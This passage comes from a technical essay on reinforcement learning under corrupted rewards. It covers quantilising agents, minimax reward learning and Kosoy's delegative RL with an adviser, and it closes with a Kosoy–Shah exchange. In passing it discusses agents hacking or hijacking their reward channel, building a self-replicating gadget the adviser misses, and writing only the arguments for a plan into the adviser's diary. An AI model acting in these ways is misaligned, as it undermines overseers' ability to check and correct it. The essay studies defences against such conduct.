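If the robot knows that people tend to be wrong about marble, their answers are still useful. They name A 40% of the time if A is better and 60% of the time if B is, so the robot only has to take the less popular product. How many answers it needs depends on what else it knows about the surfaces:

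| What the robot can do | Answers needed for a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|
| Can't recognise marble, so it pools all the answers | about 27,000 |
| Recognises marble when it comes up | about 1,300 |
| Can ask about marble only | about 65 |

The first robot has to tell a rate of 49.5% from one of 50.5%. The second needs 65 answers about marble and has to wait for them. An oracle that flags the unreliable questions lets the first robot do as well as the second, or as well as the third if it can use the flags to choose its questions. Each step cuts the number of answers needed by a factor of 20, because one surface in twenty is marble.

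Could a cleverer method help the second robot? The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which Maity and Mitra also use, limits how well any method can separate two hypotheses. After $Q$ questions, of which a share $\alpha$ are about marble, the chance of error in at least one of the two cases is at least

$$\tfrac14\, e^{-0.081\,\alpha Q}.$$

The number 0.081 measures how well one answer about marble distinguishes the cases. If people are right with probability $\tfrac12 - b$ and $b$ is small, this number is roughly $8b^2$. The robot needs at least 400 questions to get the error down to 5%, so its 1,300 can't be reduced by much more than a factor of 3.

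The robot's chance of error falls exponentially as it asks more questions, so reducing that chance to one in a million raises the lower bound only from 400 questions to about 3,100. The number of questions grows like $1/(\alpha b^2)$, so rare topics and answers close to a coin flip require many questions, but always a finite number.

### When nobody knows which way people lean

All of this assumed that the robot knew people were usually wrong about marble. If it doesn't, there are four cases to consider.

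| Better product on marble | People's answers about marble | Share naming A |
|---|---|---|
| A | right 40% of the time | 40% |
| B | right 60% of the time | 40% |
| B | right 40% of the time | 60% |
| A | right 60% of the time | 60% |

The first two rows predict the same answers, and so do the last two, because the labels stay the same when both the better product and the direction of the bias change. The robot can find out from 65 answers whether people favour A or B, but it can't find out whether they are right, even from a million answers.

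An oracle that only marks marble as unreliable doesn't help here, since the robot still can't tell whether to follow the answers or reverse them. The robot also needs to know the direction of the bias or a limit on its size. If people score the products and the better one deserves 0.2 more, a bias that shifts the difference by at most 0.1 still leaves the better product ahead on average. The robot can then trust the order of the average scores, but only because someone has guaranteed that limit.

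In this example, enough answers will overcome a bad prior about the products if the robot knows how often people are wrong, but the answers can't show whether people are usually right. Suppose the robot knows that people are usually wrong, but starts with odds of a million to one against the better product. Each answer multiplies those odds by 1.5, up or down, and it takes about 170 answers on average to bring them back to even. Further answers then tend to favor the better product. Now suppose the robot starts with even odds between the products and gives a probability of 90% to people being usually right, whichever product is better. If 40% of the answers name A, the robot will conclude with 90% probability that B is better, and asking more people won't change that probability.

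In the garden, the prior determined the result only within a range of 1/9. Here it determines the entire difference between the two products, even though people's answers are only slightly biased and marble is rare. A flag can still be useful, because the robot can use it to choose which question to take to someone who can check. As with a safe state, one reliable test of both products on a marble tile would establish the difference that the survey can't.

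## When the agent must act without knowing which rewards are corrupt

Often nobody can test the marble tile. If the robot also can't check one room's reward from another, and true rewards don't vary smoothly, it has to choose a room without ever finding out which sensors are broken. It can still limit the harm from a bad choice by picking at random among the rooms that look good, planning for the worst true reward that fits its data, or leaving dangerous decisions to a person.

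### Picking at random from the top

Everitt and colleagues study random choice with a quantilising agent, an idea from a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor. The agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one state uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, goes there and stays.

Suppose a house has a hundred risky rooms, whose sensors read 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Either every sensor works, or the readings of the best and worst rooms are swapped. With $\delta = 0.86$, the agent picks from fifteen rooms.

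| Agent | Expected loss per step, all sensors work | Expected loss per step, readings swapped |
|---|---|---|
| RL agent, in the room that reads 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Quantilising agent | 0.07 | 0.136 |

The quantilising agent gives up 0.07 per step when nothing is wrong. In return, the swap costs it 0.136 instead of 0.99.

The general result covers environments with $n$ states, none of them known to be safe and at most $q$ of them corrupt. It also needs the easy conditions from the case of two corrupt states: the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. With the threshold $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/n}$, the quantilising agent then satisfies

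$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi^{\delta},t)\;\le\;1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/n}\right)^2.$$

The proof is short:

1. The random walk eventually reaches every state, and the agent can stay wherever it likes, so only its final choice affects long-run regret.
2. Let $k$ be the number of states that read at least $\delta$. At most $q$ of them are corrupt, and at worst those are worth 0. The rest have correct readings, so they are worth at least $\delta$. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least $\delta(1 - q/k)$.
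3. At most $\delta n$ states have a reward below $\delta$, so $k$ is at least $(1-\delta)n$. This gives an expected true reward of at least $\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)n}\right)$.
4. A higher threshold raises the first factor but leaves fewer states to choose from, which lowers the second. The product is greatest at $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/n}$, where it equals $(1-\sqrt{q/n})^2$. An informed policy gets at most 1 per step, and the bound follows.

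Step 3 has a small gap. The high-reward condition is about true rewards, but $k$ counts readings, and a broken sensor could keep a good state out of the draw by giving it a low reading. The bound still holds, because a sensor failure that lowers a good state's reading can't also raise a bad state's. At least $m = (1-\delta)n$ states are truly worth $\delta$ or more. If $c$ of them read too low, at most $q - c$ bad states can read too high, so the share of good states in the draw is at least $(m-c)/(m+q-2c)$. At the chosen threshold, this is smallest when $c = 0$, where it equals $m/(m+q)$, which is more than the $1 - q/m$ that the proof needs.

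If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step. If 4% are corrupt, the threshold is 0.8 and the bound on the loss is 0.36. If two of 100 rooms are corrupt, the bound is 0.26, whereas the CR agent could lose 0.99 under the same limits. When corruption is rare, the bound is roughly $2\sqrt{q/n}$, so halving it requires cutting the number of corrupt states to about a quarter. In the three-room house with two corrupt rooms, the bound of 0.97 is useless because no policy can lose more than 0.67 there.

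### Why the CR agent never flips a coin

If the CR agent chooses a room at random, its expected true reward is the average of the rooms' expected true rewards. That average can't exceed the highest of them, so the agent can always do at least as well by choosing the room with the highest expected true reward.

Worst-case regret works differently because the worst environment depends on the policy. If an agent always goes to the same room after the same readings, there may be an environment in which that room is worthless. If it picks one of fifteen rooms at random, then with two broken sensors at most two of them can be worthless, and the agent usually ends up in one of the others. Everitt and colleagues extend their comparison with sorting, where shuffling a list first means that no particular list is reliably slow to sort.

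They add that randomisation would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were placed at random. This is right if a fault is equally likely at any reading, since the room with the highest reading is then probably fine and leaving it only loses reward. But a fault that raises the reading puts a bad room into the top group even when its location is random. In the earlier house, where one randomly chosen sensor out of a hundred was stuck at 1, the RL agent lost about 0.25 per step on average. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.9 would lose about 0.09, and the CR agent with the right prior would lose 0.01.

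It also matters what the agent randomises over. Soft-max, a common exploration method, randomises over actions and takes the better-looking ones more often. In the earlier house, nine of ten actions lead to the shower, so soft-max does badly if the shower's high reading is false. A quantilising agent whose threshold admits both rooms is equally likely to choose either, however many actions lead to each.

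### When the agent can't stay in one place

In most real tasks, an agent can't collect reward by staying in one state, so it has to choose between policies instead of states. Picking at random among the policies with the highest observed reward isn't enough, because a thousand of them might take different routes to the same broken shower and get all their reward there.

Everitt and colleagues therefore track which states each policy gets its reward from. A state's contribution to a policy is the share of time the policy spends there multiplied by the observed reward. The agent assigns each candidate policy a set of states, with no overlap between the sets. A set of $k$ states supports its policy at level $\delta$ if each state contributes at least $\delta/k$. The agent then draws a state at random from all the sets and follows that state's policy. This favours policies that collect reward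 in many states, which only a lot of corruption could make worthless.

If the sets contain $K$ states in total, the agent's regret per step is at most $1 - \delta(1 - q/K)$. This bound can be weak. Suppose a policy cycles through four states, two of which give a reward of 1. It spends a quarter of its time in each state, so $\delta$ can be at most 1/2, and the bound is at least 1/2 even if no rewards are corrupt. The bound is weak partly because it compares the agent with a policy that gets a reward of 1 at every step, when the best possible policy may be the same cycle.

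Everitt and colleagues offer this agent for theoretical purposes only, because it has to estimate the value of every stationary policy, meaning a fixed rule for choosing an action in each state. With ten rooms and ten actions, there are ten billion such rules, even without counting those that randomise.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" speculates about how much observed reward a quantilising agent would have to give up in the paper's two main examples. In the boat race, going round in circles scored only about 20% more than winning, so the agent could probably choose from a wide range of winning policies by giving up about 20% of its observed reward. An agent that can hijack its reward channel might have to give up much more. But hijacking may take a rare and deliberate sequence of actions, in which case a random draw would probably not select it.

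### A test on a small grid

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple version of the agent on a small grid of tiles. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps, and the table gives its average true reward per step. The last row isn't from their paper. It shows the average true reward from choosing uniformly at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

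| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Soft-max Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even draw | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With four goal tiles, the quantilising agents got a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, and Q-learning got almost none. Their observed rewards were nearly the same, at about 0.92, so someone who saw only those couldn't have told which agents were getting true reward.

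The result for one goal tile doesn't match the agent's definition. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so each excludes the empty tiles and leaves the same two candidates. The agent should therefore choose the goal tile half the time and average 0.45. At the highest threshold it averaged 0.049, which corresponds to finding the goal in about one run in twenty. Chance can't explain a gap that large over 100 runs, so the program presumably didn't choose evenly between the two tiles.

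The experiment also doesn't test the theorem, which applies only when at least half the states are worth 0.5 or more. Here at most four tiles were worth more than 0.1. If the theorem did apply, having one tile in 25 corrupt would give the bound of 0.36. Since it doesn't, the loss of about 0.85 with one goal tile and the highest threshold doesn't contradict the bound, nor do the good results with four goal tiles confirm it.

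Outcomes also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. A quantilising agent picks a state at random once and then stays there, so in a given run it gets either about 0.9 or about 0 at every step.

### Planning for the worst compatible reward

The quantilising agent uses only its readings and a threshold. An agent that can work out every true reward function compatible with its data can instead choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli, develops this approach for feedback such as demonstrations and comparisons. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary compatible reward function and treat it as the true one.

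Lazzati and Metelli call the set of compatible reward functions the feasible set, $\mathcal R$. Let $L(r, x)$ be the loss from choosing $x$ if the true reward function is $r$. Their rule is to choose an $x$ that attains

$$\min_{x}\,\max_{r \in \mathcal R}\, L(r, x).$$

This approach uses the worst case because it assumes no probability distribution over the feasible set. The smallest worst-case loss the agent can achieve measures how uninformative the feedback is for the decision. In the three-room house, eleven reward functions were compatible with the readings, and the robot could guarantee a loss of no more than 1/3 per step by visiting the rooms in turn. The readings therefore have an uninformativeness of 1/3 for choosing where to go. If the agent has to estimate some quantities from samples, such as how often a policy visits each state, the estimation adds a further error, which shrinks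 with more samples.

In the paper's example, Alice cares about three kinds of object on a road, and a learner must estimate how much more she would like one driving policy than another. The correct answer is 0.39. The answers compatible with six pieces of feedback run from −0.62 to 1.02. The rule picks the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be off by more than 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary compatible reward function could be off by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the learner still can't be sure which policy Alice prefers.

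The rule can give strange results if the agent uses it to choose a reward function instead of a policy. In the two-room house with readings of 1/2 and 1, the rooms' true rewards could be (1/2, 1), (1, 1) or (1, 1/2). The reward function that minimizes the greatest distance to these three is (3/4, 3/4). The robot knows that this function is false, because at least one room must be worth 1. Lazzati and Metelli note that the best compromise can lie outside the feasible set. This function also ties the rooms again, so a robot acting on it could lose 1/2 per step. Applying the rule directly to policies limits the loss to 1/4.

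The Rob-ReL algorithm can compare only two policies, and it needs a convex feasible set, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its points. A limit on the number of corrupt states splits the feasible set into pieces, one for each set of sensors that might be broken. With a hundred rooms and up to two corrupt, the robot would have to run the algorithm for 4,950 pairs of rooms.

### Leaving some decisions to an adviser

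So far the robot has been free to look into every room before choosing one. That isn't safe if entering a room can damage the robot permanently. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example. In one environment, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action $b$ leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent can find out which environment it is in only by trying an action, and if it tries the wrong one, it can't go back. Every algorithm therefore has linear regret in at least one of the two environments.

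Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, gives the agent an extra option. At any step it can delegate, which means that an adviser picks the action and the agent sees both the action and its result. An earlier version, Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, also allows for corrupt states, in which neither the reward signal nor the adviser is reliable. The agent has to start in an uncorrupt state. As long as it is in one, the adviser

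- must never take an action that could lead to a corrupt state,
- must never take an action that does lasting damage to future reward,
- must take some nearly optimal action with a probability above a fixed $\varepsilon$.

The environment must also always provide a nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption. The method for spiky corruption required a similar condition, that an optimal policy stays out of corrupt states.

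These conditions allow a very unskilled adviser. If ten actions are all safe and only one is good, an adviser who picks among them at random meets the conditions for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/10. Always delegating to this adviser would give the agent linear regret, so the agent has to find the good action itself.

In this setting a hypothesis specifies how the environment works, which states are corrupt and how the adviser behaves. Kosoy replaces all the states that a hypothesis calls corrupt with a single inescapable state of zero reward. Under a hypothesis in which the shower is corrupt, entering it is then as bad as destroying the robot, whatever the sensor there would read. The rest is a Bayesian algorithm, which the 2019 paper spells out for the case without corrupt states:

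1. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, using its posterior probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis that it hasn't ruled out. If the adviser might take the same action under all of them, the agent goes ahead.
3. Otherwise it delegates.
4. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis that falls below a small threshold.

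The check in step 2 protects the agent because the adviser never takes a dangerous action under the true hypothesis. An action that passes the check is therefore safe, unless the agent has mistakenly discarded the true hypothesis.

Suppose the robot starts each day in the hall and chooses between the kitchen and the shower. It considers two hypotheses equally likely. In the first, the shower is corrupt and the adviser always chooses the kitchen. In the second, both rooms are fine, the shower is better, and the adviser chooses it 20% of the time. Whenever the robot plans to go to the shower, it delegates to the adviser. If the adviser goes to the shower, the first hypothesis is ruled out. Each time the adviser chooses the kitchen, the odds on the second hypothesis fall by a fifth, and after 21 such choices in a row its probability is below 1%. If the robot's threshold is 1%, it then discards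 the second hypothesis and never enters the shower. If the shower was in fact good, there was about a 0.9% chance that the adviser would choose the kitchen 21 times in a row.

The robot gets information about the shower from the adviser's choices in the hall, not from the shower's own sensor, much as it did with decoupled feedback. It doesn't have to learn what the shower is really worth, because it stays out of any room that the adviser might have reason to avoid.

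### How good is the guarantee?

Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that the agent plans over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1. For any finite set of hypotheses that meet the conditions and agree about rewards in uncorrupt states, Kosoy proves that some policy has a regret of

$$O\big((1-\gamma)^{1/4}\big)$$

under every one of them. Over $t$ steps this comes to a total loss on the order of $t^{3/4}$, which is sublinear. Regret per step falls slowly, however, and it takes a horizon 10,000 times as long to reduce the bound by a factor of 10. In the version without corrupt states, the number of delegations grows only like $t^{1/4}$, so the same lengthening of the horizon requires about ten times as many.

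The number of hypotheses, $N$, matters more than these rates suggest. The bound in the 2019 paper grows at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$, which is a factor of 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Even if the unspecified constant in the bound is only 1, the bound then doesn't fall below the largest possible regret until the horizon exceeds a trillion steps. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

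Kosoy calls the conditions on the adviser unrealistic for humans, since they assume someone who can already avoid every catastrophe. A single mistake by the adviser can mislead the robot. Suppose the robot is 99% sure the shower is corrupt, and the adviser walks into it once without thinking. Every hypothesis in which the shower is corrupt assigned that action zero probability, so Bayes' rule eliminates them all. From then on, the robot treats the shower as safe and believes its reading.

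### Where do the hypotheses come from?

In June 2019 Kosoy discussed the method online with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written about it. Shah at first wondered whether it would help against reward hacking if its safety depended on the adviser never exploring places where hacking could happen. Kosoy asked whether an agent should explore a state in which someone has scrambled a person's brain to make them give high rewards. Shah agreed that it shouldn't, but reframed the objection, saying that the agent needs the right set of hypotheses and that this seemed to be the main difficulty.

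Kosoy replied that the hypotheses should ultimately come from something like the universal prior (a simplicity prior over all computable environments) or from whatever practical substitute makes a generally intelligent system possible. On this view, choosing a prior for safety is no harder than choosing one for capability. A system powerful enough to matter must already model people in detail, so modelling an adviser adds little difficulty.

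Shah thought this was wrong but found it hard to say exactly why. A real system's prior would probably contain many more hypotheses for capable behaviour than for behaviour that is both capable and safe. Shah also expected future systems to have no explicit prior, and doubted that any implicit one would look like the universal prior. Kosoy answered that it makes no difference whether the prior is explicit. Kosoy used "prior" to mean whichever probability distribution gives the best regret bound for the algorithm, and argued that any reasonable algorithm has to favour simple hypotheses. The exchange ended without agreement on this point.

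Kosoy is probably right that a very capable system would have the concepts it needs to describe an adviser and a corrupt state. But a prior broad enough for general capability would also include worlds in which the adviser sometimes enters corrupt states by mistake, and the theorem covers only classes of worlds in which this never happens. Someone has to remove the other worlds from the prior. Favoring simpler hypotheses won't remove them, for much the same reason that it couldn't help Armstrong and Mindermann's learner identify which human actions are mistakes.

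They came closer to agreeing about a different worry. Shah imagined an agent that builds a complicated gadget, which the adviser doesn't recognise as a self-replicating robot. Kosoy answered that advisers don't carry out plans they don't understand, so the agent can't either. To keep this from ruling out every complicated plan, the adviser could keep a diary of their reasoning, and the agent would have to write an explanation there that the adviser could have written. Shah liked the idea, but Kosoy conceded that it isn't enough by itself, because an agent could write down every argument for a plan and leave out every argument against it.

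Shah also asked whether delegation amounts to a person reviewing all the agent's actions, but with fewer reviews. Kosoy said the current version more or less does, provided the reviewer is conservative. Kosoy also called the model extremely simplified, because each state is either corrupt or not and the adviser avoids corruption with certainty. A better version would let corruption build up gradually and, borrowing from quantilisation, limit how far the agent's policy can depart from the adviser's.
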